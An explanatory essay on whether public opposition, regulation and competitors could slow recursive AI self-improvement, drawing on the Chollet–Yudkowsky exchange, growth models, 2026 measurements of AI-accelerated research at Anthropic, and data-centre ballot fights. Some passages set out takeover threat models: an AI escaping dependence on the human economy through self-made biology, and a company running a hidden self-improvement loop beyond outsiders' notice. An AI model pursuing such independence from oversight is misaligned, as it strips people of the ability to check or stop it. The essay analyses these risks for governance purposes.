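# Would reactions from society and competitors slow recursive AI self-improvement?

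## Historical comparisons: Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, very rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) once AI systems become good at designing AI systems. The mathematician Irving John Good proposed the idea in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

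The mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. In this weak sense, the process is already under way. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its own software, according to Salvaggio. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stronger sense, reserving "full" recursive self-improvement for systems that can build their own successors entirely. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that an explosion would further require the loop to be closed, each round to bring a bigger gain than the last, and the process to keep running without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert doubts the last condition and expects the trend to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

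People who worry about an intelligence explosion usually have in mind a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in months or less. Whether the rest of the world would slow this process depends on whether self-improvement provokes reactions, whether those reactions reach the work by which AI improves AI, and whether they take effect soon enough to matter. The best-known exchange on the subject dates from 2017 and is mostly about the more general question of whether anything that improves itself can grow exponentially for long.

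### Chollet's essay

François Chollet, then a Google engineer known for the widely used deep learning library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for the first machine able to start the self-improvement loop. He answered Chollet almost paragraph by paragraph in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded.

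Chollet argued in the essay that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, tools and other people, so improving the brain alone achieves about as much as speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He also argued that people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world, and that no single human has designed an intelligence greater than their own; civilization does that kind of work, slowly. In a LessWrong discussion titled *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, one reader replied that by this logic nobody could make a computer faster by buying a better processor without also upgrading the keyboard and mouse.

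Chollet then turned to history, observing that self-improving systems are all around us. Better manufacturing robots manufacture better robots, a larger empire has more means to expand, and an investor with more money can make more money. None of these has led to runaway growth. He attributed this to "contingent bottlenecks, diminishing returns, and counter-reactions arising from the broader context", and concluded that such systems improve along a straight line or an S-shaped curve.

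Chollet did not distinguish between the three obstacles, but they work differently. A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the whole process once the other parts have improved. If AI writes code instantly but a test run on scarce chips still takes a week, development can go no faster than the test runs allow. Diminishing returns mean that each further improvement takes more effort than the one before, even with nothing in short supply. A counter-reaction is something that the improvement provokes and that then works against it. In Chollet's words, "antagonistic processes will arise in response to recursive self-improvement and squash it". Scarce chips limit a laboratory from the first day, but opposition takes time to form, so counter-reactions are the only one of the three with a response lag, the delay between an advance and the reaction to it taking effect.

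Chollet's examples are milder than the word "antagonistic" suggests. A brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. People with very high IQs may be more prone to certain mental illnesses. As knowledge grows, scientists spend longer in training and specialize more narrowly. These are coordination problems and limits set by context, and they don't involve anyone's opposition. The empire is the only item on his list that would ordinarily face organized enemies. Applying "counter-reactions" to voters, regulators and rival laboratories therefore extends his argument. The extension is natural, since governments and competitors are clearly part of the "broader context", but it needs its own evidence because the length of scientific training doesn't help predict whether a legislature will act.

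Chollet also made his claim in mathematical form. Would recursively improving a quantity X not make it grow exponentially? No, he answered, because no complex real-world system can be modelled as

X(t + 1) = a · X(t), with a greater than 1.

Here X(t) is the size of whatever is growing at step t, and the rule multiplies it by the same factor a at every step, so after n steps it has grown by a factor of aⁿ. With a = 1.03 and a step of one year, it doubles about every 23 years. The rule is demanding because a must stay constant, which means each step has to add the same *proportion* to X however large X has become. Chollet's obstacles are all reasons to expect a to fall towards 1 as the system grows. If a falls just fast enough that every step adds the same absolute amount, growth is linear. If it falls faster still, X can level off at a ceiling, as in an S-curve.

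### Science as the test case

Chollet's main evidence was science, which he considered the closest thing we have to a self-improving superhuman AI. Science produces technology, such as computers and the internet, that in turn speeds up science. Yet in the 2017 essay he judged that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920.

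He gave a fuller version in a 2019 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*. He argued that people who think scientific progress is exponential tend to point to the number of papers or patents, which measures an input, the number of people working in science. To measure output, he cited a survey by the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen and a co-author. By Chollet's account, they asked experts to rate the significance of each major discovery of the past 100 to 150 years. If scientific output were growing exponentially, the significance per decade should rise steeply, because discoveries would be coming faster or mattering more. Instead, it stayed roughly flat in physics, biology and medicine, while the number of researchers and their computing power rose exponentially. On this view, science uses exponentially more resources to make about the same progress each year.

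Chollet gave two explanations in the interview for why progress stays linear, and they have different consequences for AI. One is friction. The first person to work on information theory could make easy discoveries, while later researchers must learn far more before they can contribute, coordinate with far more colleagues and pay for far costlier experiments. He compared this to a device that accelerates in proportion to its own acceleration. In the real world, air resistance would limit it to some top speed, and without air, another limit would take over. The other explanation is closer to economics. He suggested that resources adjust to keep progress linear "because we as a community expect linear progress", much as in a market for discoveries. Friction might well slow AI research too, but the second explanation depends on how much people choose to invest. It would no longer hold if a few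 companies decided they wanted much faster progress than usual and could pay for it.

In 2019, Chollet called his argument an intuition, "not like a mathematical proof of anything", meant to question a dominant narrative. This is much weaker than the "impossibility" in the essay's title. When Lex Fridman brought up the game of Go, Chollet also granted that something like an explosion of ability is probably possible "to some extent" within a single domain.

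The evidence is open to dispute. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but wrote on his blog in December 2017 that scientific progress has been accelerating, because scientists use its results to make more progress. He gave examples of this feedback, such as quantum physics helping to build computers and computers helping to do physics, but no measurements. The view of Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is closer to Chollet's. In a note on Anthropic's figures about its own automation, Narayanan describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers become more productive while collective progress slows by most measures. He thinks AI makes this worse because people who consult the same models come to have similar ideas, though he suspects it is too early to tell whether AI companies will suffer from it.

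A LessWrong commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* pointed out that people tend to perceive quantities on a logarithmic scale, so exponential gains in computer performance feel like steady gains in usefulness. If the experts judged "significance" in the same way, a flat line of ratings is compatible with an exponential rise in what they were rating. The survey cannot settle this, because nobody has a unit of scientific progress that is independent of human judgment.

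Even if Chollet is entirely right about science, it does not follow that AI progress would be slow. The simplest formula that fits his description makes accumulated progress proportional to the logarithm of the resources spent. If resources grow by a fixed percentage each year, progress is linear, as he found, but its slope depends on that percentage. If research effort grew tenfold a year instead of 4 percent, progress would still be linear but nearly sixty times as steep. So the evidence from science, taken at face value, shows that a self-improving process needs fast-growing inputs. It is little help in estimating how fast those inputs can grow when the researchers are programs. The supply of chips, electricity and money is therefore the obvious place for a reaction to slow the process.

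### Yudkowsky's answers

In reply to the formula, Yudkowsky said the claim that nothing complex grows exponentially seemed "refuted by a single glance at world GDP" (the total value of what the world economy produces). He inferred that if the world economy keeps growing, every input it truly needs must be keeping pace, and people must have found a way around every input that is not.

Yudkowsky made the same point about intention for bottlenecks in general. Smart agents deliberately try to get round them and often succeed, "which is why the world economy continues to grow", he wrote in the MIRI reply, "instead of having run out of wheat in 1200 CE". This seems right as a description of economic history, and it weakens the analogy with air resistance, because people who need a scarce material can look for a substitute, while wanting to go faster does nothing to thin the air.

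Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. Human players had built up a vast store of recorded games and teaching, and no human starting without it could reinvent enough to beat a strong professional. The earlier program AlphaGo started from this store, but less than two years later AlphaGo Zero did without it and reached a far superhuman level in three days by playing against itself. The example answers several of Chollet's claims, including the idea that the best human performance shows where the limits lie. It also shows one research programme removing a supposed bottleneck, the accumulated knowledge of a civilization. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and the general problem of reasoning well.

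Go differs from AI research in at least one way that matters for reactions from society and competitors. A Go program can generate its own experience as fast as its hardware allows, under rules that never change, and nobody outside the game has a reason to interfere. AI research needs slow experiments on expensive machines, and the companies that do it have competitors, regulators and neighbours. AlphaGo Zero also did not design its own successor, and Yudkowsky himself said that nothing resembling a seed AI was involved. The case supports the narrower claim that ability can rise very quickly in a domain where feedback is quick and easy to get.

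Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks slow progress. But he called it startling that Chollet had written that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". He asked his readers to imagine AI researchers sped up a thousandfold who still have computers but cannot run new physics or biology experiments. He allowed that progress might then be only 50 times as fast, and that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would probably speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most. These figures are guesses, but they show how close the two men were on this point, since a fiftyfold gain from a thousandfold speed-up would be expected if about 2 percent of the work did not speed up at all. That small share would remove 95 percent of the potential gain, though progress at fifty times the present pace would still transform the world.

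Newer evidence is mixed. Narayanan takes software engineering as a precedent: many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code, and they ship somewhat faster, but it remains unclear whether their users are better off. He expects people to remain the bottleneck because they do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify and still essential. Chollet now seems more open to progress without bottlenecks. In January 2025 he announced a new AI laboratory, Ndea, and gave it "a small but real chance" of creating AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and can "keep improving over time with no bottlenecks in sight", as quoted in The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns*. In its Y Combinator profile, *Ndea*, the company goes further, saying that faster scientific progress hinges "on one factor", AI capable of independent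 invention. These statements promote a company and don't retract Chollet's earlier argument, and steady improvement without bottlenecks need not be exponential. But they are hard to reconcile with his essay, which argues that some other part of the system *inevitably* becomes the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky replied that the objection that everything eventually runs into limits commits a fallacy he calls "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite, for example, but it would still kill someone in a fireproof suit. The speed of light and the supply of atoms do cap growth, but those caps are far too high to be reassuring. The same reply applies to S-curves in general. An S-curve looks exponential in its early part, and the risk depends on whether it levels off slightly above human ability or a million times above it. Chollet did not estimate where the ceiling is, and Yudkowsky did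 not show that the practical ceilings, as opposed to the physical ones, are high.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet also contains an argument that, if correct, would make most social reactions irrelevant. Chollet had described software as one cog in a larger economy, which limits how useful it can be. Yudkowsky responded that an AI might learn to design proteins that fold into any shape it wanted. It could then build its own biology and eventually von Neumann machines, which copy themselves from raw materials. He asked in what sense it would still depend on the human economy. If it no longer needed anything from people, laws, boycotts and power cuts could not constrain it. This endpoint is coherent, but Yudkowsky gave no evidence about how soon it might arrive. Until then, the AI depends on people to manufacture its chips and supply its electricity, so a reaction could still have an effect. The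 argument therefore makes timing more important but does not show that reactions would come too late.

Yudkowsky "broadly" agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science, and blamed "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", a problem he would not expect within a single unified agent. Each new human also has to learn everything from the beginning, while a program can be copied. Flo Crivello developed the point about copying in a separate reply to Chollet, *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. He argued that we cannot make more copies of a really smart person, but with a working seed AI somebody could flip a switch and have a million. He compared this with an experiment in which 1.2 million people jointly played a Pokémon game online and took 394 hours to finish it, when one child can do so in about 25.

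Copying is a real advantage, and Chollet has no good answer to it in his essay. Yudkowsky's claim that bureaucracy explains the slowdown is weaker. He offered no evidence that institutions, rather than the difficulty of the remaining problems, caused it, and he admitted that we may be running out of physics to discover. He also assumed a "single unified agent." AI systems that do research today work for companies with managers, security reviews and budgets, so they face some of the bureaucracy he hoped they would escape.

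### How far the growth of the economy carries

Yudkowsky's example of world GDP does refute the sentence in Chollet's essay that he was answering. The world economy is as complex as any system we know, and its modern history can fairly be described as growth by a roughly steady percentage. Crivello pointed to GDP per head over the past five centuries, which removes the effect of a growing population. The LessWrong commenters added population growth and nuclear chain reactions as examples. Chollet could still claim that all such growth eventually slows, and Crivello conceded that world population growth may already be slowing. But that is a much weaker claim than the one in the essay, and it is enough to reply that growth can have a limit and still do harm.

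GDP growth does not show how fast AI self-improvement would be. An economy that grows 3 percent a year needs about 234 years to become a thousand times larger, while a fast takeoff would require change on some comparable scale within months. Both can obey the same equation, with a different factor a and a different length of step, so the existence of GDP growth is not evidence that a fast takeoff is likely. Yudkowsky complained that Chollet's definition of self-improvement covers any positive feedback, from investing to nuclear fission, even though some loops run enormously faster than others. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the related point that AI growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity, and that much depends on how long each cycle of the loop takes. Yudkowsky did not claim to have shown that a takeoff would be fast. He wrote that his reply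 "doesn't try to carry the entire case" and examines only whether Chollet's arguments are valid.

GDP has another weakness as a guide to reactions, which neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky raised. It is a total, so when one industry stalls, whether for lack of materials or because the public has turned against it, money and labour move elsewhere and GDP keeps rising. Yudkowsky is right that the economy bypasses whatever fails to keep up, but it may bypass the technology under discussion and still grow steadily.

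The LessWrong reader who examined Chollet's essay most thoroughly found only one valid argument in it, the section on bottlenecks and antagonistic processes, and thought even that restated what the economist Robin Hanson had argued years earlier. The half of that section about antagonistic processes got the least attention. Chollet illustrated it with coordination problems. Yudkowsky came closest to applying it to politics when he wrote that the economy keeps growing "despite even the antagonistic processes of", but he broke off there, saying he would rather not divert the conversation into politics.

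## Growth models: how strong and how early a reaction must be

Economists have begun to quantify the feedback from better AI to faster AI research, which neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky did. Their models also show which part of this feedback loop a reaction would have to weaken. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if a laboratory hired nobody and bought no more chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that reaches infinity in finite time.

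### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In their model, people and AI systems together search for better algorithms. Better algorithms yield a more capable AI from the same amount of training compute (the computing power spent on training a model), and the more capable AI adds to the next round of research. The strength of the loop depends on three elasticities, an elasticity being the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. The return to research measures how far algorithms improve when research effort grows, and it falls as ideas get harder to find. The other two measure how far research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how far capability grows when algorithms improve. Progress accelerates by itself if

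return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

The numbers multiply together because an improvement has to pass through all three links before it produces a further improvement. If the further improvement is larger than the first, each round goes faster than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven index points. The remaining elasticity, the response of research productivity to capability, must then exceed about 0.15, because 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1. This means each extra index point has to make research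 about 15 percent more productive. Seven points would then roughly triple research effort, enough to triple efficiency again.

Nobody has measured that elasticity directly, so they estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain. That works out to a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, which makes the product of the three numbers about 0.6.

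The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and coding and other human tasks are only part of research, so the true value may be lower still. But 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. The return to research is also uncertain. The estimates they list for algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year in small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With input growth unchanged, a tenfold rate would lower the threshold to about 7 percent a point, below the reported 9 percent, while a 2.5-fold rate would raise it to 18 percent. The calibration also leaves out the loop in which better AI earns money that buys more chips, because the authors consider it slower. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but do not rule it out in the near future.

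The condition already assumes that outside inputs have stopped growing. If the product is above 1, society therefore cannot end the acceleration by freezing a laboratory's supply of chips and staff, unless the freeze also weakens one of the three links.

### Two kinds of brake

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on the kind of brake. Let capability A start at 1 and grow according to

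dA/dt = A^1.2.

The left side is the speed of progress. Because the exponent is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises. The solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, which grows without bound as t approaches 5.

If a reaction halves the speed at every level of capability, the growth curve keeps its shape but takes twice as long, so growth runs away at t = 10. The reaction could instead strengthen with capability. If it has no effect when A is 1 and cuts the speed to about an eighth when A is 1,000, so that the exponent becomes 0.9, then A = (1 + 0.1t)^10. Capability still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls throughout.

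| Time | No brake | Speed halved | Brake that strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2 | 13 | 3 | 6 |
| t = 4 | 3,125 | 13 | 29 |
| t = 6 | past the runaway point | 98 | 110 |
| t = 8 | past the runaway point | 3,125 | 357 |
| t = 10 | past the runaway point | runs away | 1,024 |

Halving the speed holds capability lower than a strengthening brake does, but only until shortly after t = 6. That helps anyone who needs time to prepare. Chollet's friction, which grows as a field grows, would be a strengthening brake, and so would a rule that required more testing as a system became more capable. A fixed tax or a flat delay is closer to halving the speed.

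The response lag matters as much as the type of brake. If the strengthening brake starts only at t = 4, capability has already reached 3,125. With the same brake in place from the start, capability would not reach that level until about t = 12. At t = 5, capability is about 4,800 with the late brake and 58 with the early one. Each further unit of delay also allows more growth than the last, since unbraked capability grows about 4-fold from t = 1 to t = 2 and 32-fold from t = 3 to t = 4.

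### The case that reactions would come too late

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made timing central in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguishing a slow takeoff over decades or centuries, a moderate one over months or years, and a fast one over minutes, hours or days. Today "fast takeoff" commonly means months or less, which includes part of his moderate category. A slow takeoff leaves time for new institutions and laws. In a fast one, people hardly have time to deliberate, so the outcome depends on what they prepared beforehand. Legislatures and courts commonly take years to act, so even a moderate takeoff could be over before they respond.

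The argument is strongest for what economists call a software-only loop, in which algorithms improve while the stock of chips stays fixed. Outsiders can mainly obstruct a company's new data centres, chip purchases, product launches and sales. A single company could do without all of these for a while if it ran the loop on chips it already owned and kept the resulting models to itself. Outsiders might not notice much either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimizing algorithms while its effect on the wider economy lags. In that scenario, the kinds of events that provoke a public reaction, such as job losses and accidents, could come after most of the acceleration.

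GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 report from a research centre on AI governance, adds evidence that AI systems are taking over AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and because AI systems can run as many copies, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The report, whose authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that years of progress might fit into months, faster than society can adapt, and that a modest lead could become a decisive one. It also recommends auditors inside the companies, limits on how fast capabilities grow and the option of shutting down risky experiments. These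 recommendations make sense only if a reaction can work when governments prepare it in advance. Given these numbers, it is much harder to argue that an improvised reaction would work.

### Experiments, generations and friction

The software-only argument assumes that more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of chips. AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, so this depends on how easily reasoning can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of researchers and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, compute limits research effort however many AI researchers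 a company runs.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They got 2.58 from a model that treats all research compute alike. They got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, from a model that counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, because tests on small models may mislead. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers could set one off unaided, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

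The data are not enough to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would still hold, but if it changed, they could be wrong. The effect of reactions depends almost entirely on which model is right. If large experiments are the limit, anything that restricts computing power, including the data-centre cancellations of 2026, directly affects the self-improvement loop. If thinking can replace those experiments, such restrictions would barely affect a software-only loop.

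Laboratories might also adapt. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic advances helped large models much more than small ones, which suggests that capability would eventually stall without more training compute. But they add that researchers may have developed such algorithms because compute kept growing. In a lasting compute shortage, researchers could look for methods that suit small training runs, and any they found would weaken a cap on chips over time. Yudkowsky credited the same sort of workaround for the growth of the world economy.

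Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raises a different obstacle in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Equations like the one in the illustration treat improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in rounds, each of which takes an amount of time Ord calls the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so capability stays finite however much each round adds. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord illustrates this with an old toy model in which AI researchers design the chips they run on. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, and the next takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

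Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could shrink like this. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but better pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months and a new way of making chips takes decades. Ord thinks it more likely that growth would be faster than exponential while machines take over from people, then settle into a steady exponential at machine speed, and then plateau. Growth would not become vertical, as it does at t = 5 in the illustration, but it could still be fast. Research at a constant ten times the human pace would make a decade of progress every year. Regulators could set a minimum generation time by requiring a test period before each new model could start work on its successor, though developers might respond by making each generation a larger step.

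Ord also shows that a measurement over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how returns behave much further along the curve. This limitation applies to the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, who note that an acceleration could turn out to be temporary.

Lambert, in Interconnects, expects "lossy self-improvement", a process full of friction, for three reasons. First, AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that in the later stages of training, the last 1 to 3 percent of performance accounts for over 90 percent of the difficulty. Second, each additional agent working in parallel adds less. One researcher can direct three or four agents, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and copies of similar models tend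 to produce similar ideas. Third, people in each company decide who gets the computing budget, and Lambert doubts they would let AI systems spend billions of dollars of it unsupervised. He calls this last friction minor, but of the three it most resembles a reaction, because managers could tighten their control as the systems became more powerful.

An experiment by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, supports the point about diminishing returns. Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues report that agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements early, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer. The experiment covered a single narrow task, and the agents' improvement curve came from one run.

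### Measured speed-ups in 2026

For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the central estimate to 1.4.

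Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. These findings don't refute Lambert, who expected a year or more of rapid progress and thought AI would do well on well-specified tasks.

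Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also reviewed the company's August risk report and, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If so, even the people with the best information recognized the change late, and any reaction that waits for public evidence would start even later.

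By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI contributes a good deal to each new model while the overall pace of R&D holds steady. The discrepancy may also reflect a real change within weeks, or the difference between a safety report and an interview.

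Even a true doubling of the pace at Anthropic would not yet be self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the pace to keep rising while outside inputs stay constant. A loop well below the threshold can double the pace. Suppose the product of the three elasticities is 0.5. Each gain from new chips or staff then produces a further gain half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the original gain. Progress runs at double speed while the outside inputs keep growing, and slows when they stop growing.

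Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why even maintaining the doubled pace is hard. Progress depends on compute as well as researchers' labour, so she estimates that doubling it required speeding up labour roughly four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain that pace. She estimates that labour must by now be sped up about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff informally report. Cotra, who works at METR, takes this as a sign that the gains could soon compound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Both extrapolations hold only if the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of research, which one year of doubled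 progress does not establish.

The distinction matters for the timing of any reaction. While the product is below 1, the pace of progress still depends on a growing supply of chips, electricity, money and people, so restricting that supply slows progress directly. Once the product is above 1, the same restriction has to weaken a loop that is already speeding up.

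## Public opposition and government action in 2025 and 2026

Opponents can slow AI progress by restricting the computing power research needs, the revenue that funds it, or a company's use of AI in its own research. In 2025 and 2026 they had most of their success in restricting computing power, because data centres need land, water, electricity and local permits.

### Data-centre cancellations and ballots

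Local opposition ended six US data-centre projects in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Counts that include delays are much larger. Data Center Watch, a research initiative that tracks the opposition, lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March (*Q1 2026*, 2026), close to the scale of all of 2025.

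The rise then seems to have levelled off. For the second quarter, Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026). For the third quarter, another firm, Relae, counted 16 outright cancellations worth $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Local governments stopped 11 of them through formal denials or zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The two firms count different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

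On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). An early Ballotpedia count, cited in Kump's *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (2026), showed voters backing a ban or a pause in 38 of the 41, and by more than 70 percent in 28 of them.

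The state elections held the same day may matter more. Kump cites an estimate by the market-intelligence firm Cleanview that about 40 percent of pending US data-centre capacity is planned for states that had just elected a governor who pledged to halt or suspend building. The largest of these states is Texas, where Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes protections. During the campaign she called on the sitting governor, Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). But campaign promises can fail in a legislature. Earlier in 2026, Maine came within one House vote of passing a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch.

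Very little of this opposition is about AI research. Voters worried about electricity costs and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a report for the consultancy Carbon Direct, found that water and other burdens on local resources came up in nearly every case, and that secrecy about who was building was a dominant complaint. This opposition grows with the number and size of data centers, not with the capability of the AI. A company that improved its algorithms on chips it already had would therefore give residents no new reason to object.

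### Where refused projects go

A cancellation slows AI only if the developer does not build the same capacity somewhere else. Nobody seems to have tracked every cancelled project, but several developers did look for other sites. After residents objected, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, and began looking for another in the same county, while its largest project in the state went ahead (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft cancels Wisconsin data center after community pushback*). In Oldham County, Kentucky, a developer proposed a second site about two months after residents formed a group to fight the first (Louisville Public Media, 2025).

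Some developers look for land where local people have no say, and some governments help them get round local restrictions. In May 2026 the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 against a data centre on city land. In June, Kump writes, the federal Bureau of Land Management approved one on 88.5 acres of public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. The bureau is weighing at least 35 more data-centre applications under a July 2025 executive order meant to speed up permits. West Virginia has exempted certified data centres from county and municipal rules. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents voted against it, according to Fortune.

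Gutierrez's figures suggest that refusals still have some effect. Of 46 AI data-centre projects that ran into trouble between January 2024 and May 2026, developers withdrew 20 before a vote, 14 stalled, and only three returned in modified form. The figures cover individual proposals, so they may miss cases where a developer built the same capacity in another state.

Moving also takes time. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline had only nine outright cancellations in its database in February 2026, and that most affected projects were delayed instead. More than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 were late, though not necessarily because of opposition.

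The data centre projects cancelled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, a small share of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect US data centres to need by 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The cancelled capacity was still about two and a half times the total capacity of OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at only 1.9 gigawatts. However, many of the cancelled projects would have taken years to build, and some might never have opened.

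### Growth in computing capacity

If opposition were already restricting the supply of computing power, growth in that supply should have slowed. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, has published several estimates that measure different things.

| What Epoch AI measured | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6-fold |
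| New capacity sold each quarter | since 2024 | about 2.5-fold |
| Total capacity | since 2022 | about 3.3-fold |
| Total capacity | latest year | 2.6-fold |
| Capacity to run AI agents | latest year | 4.6-fold |

The figures for new capacity come from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), and the longer-run figure for total capacity comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The other two figures come from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power because newer chips run AI models more efficiently than their raw speed suggests.

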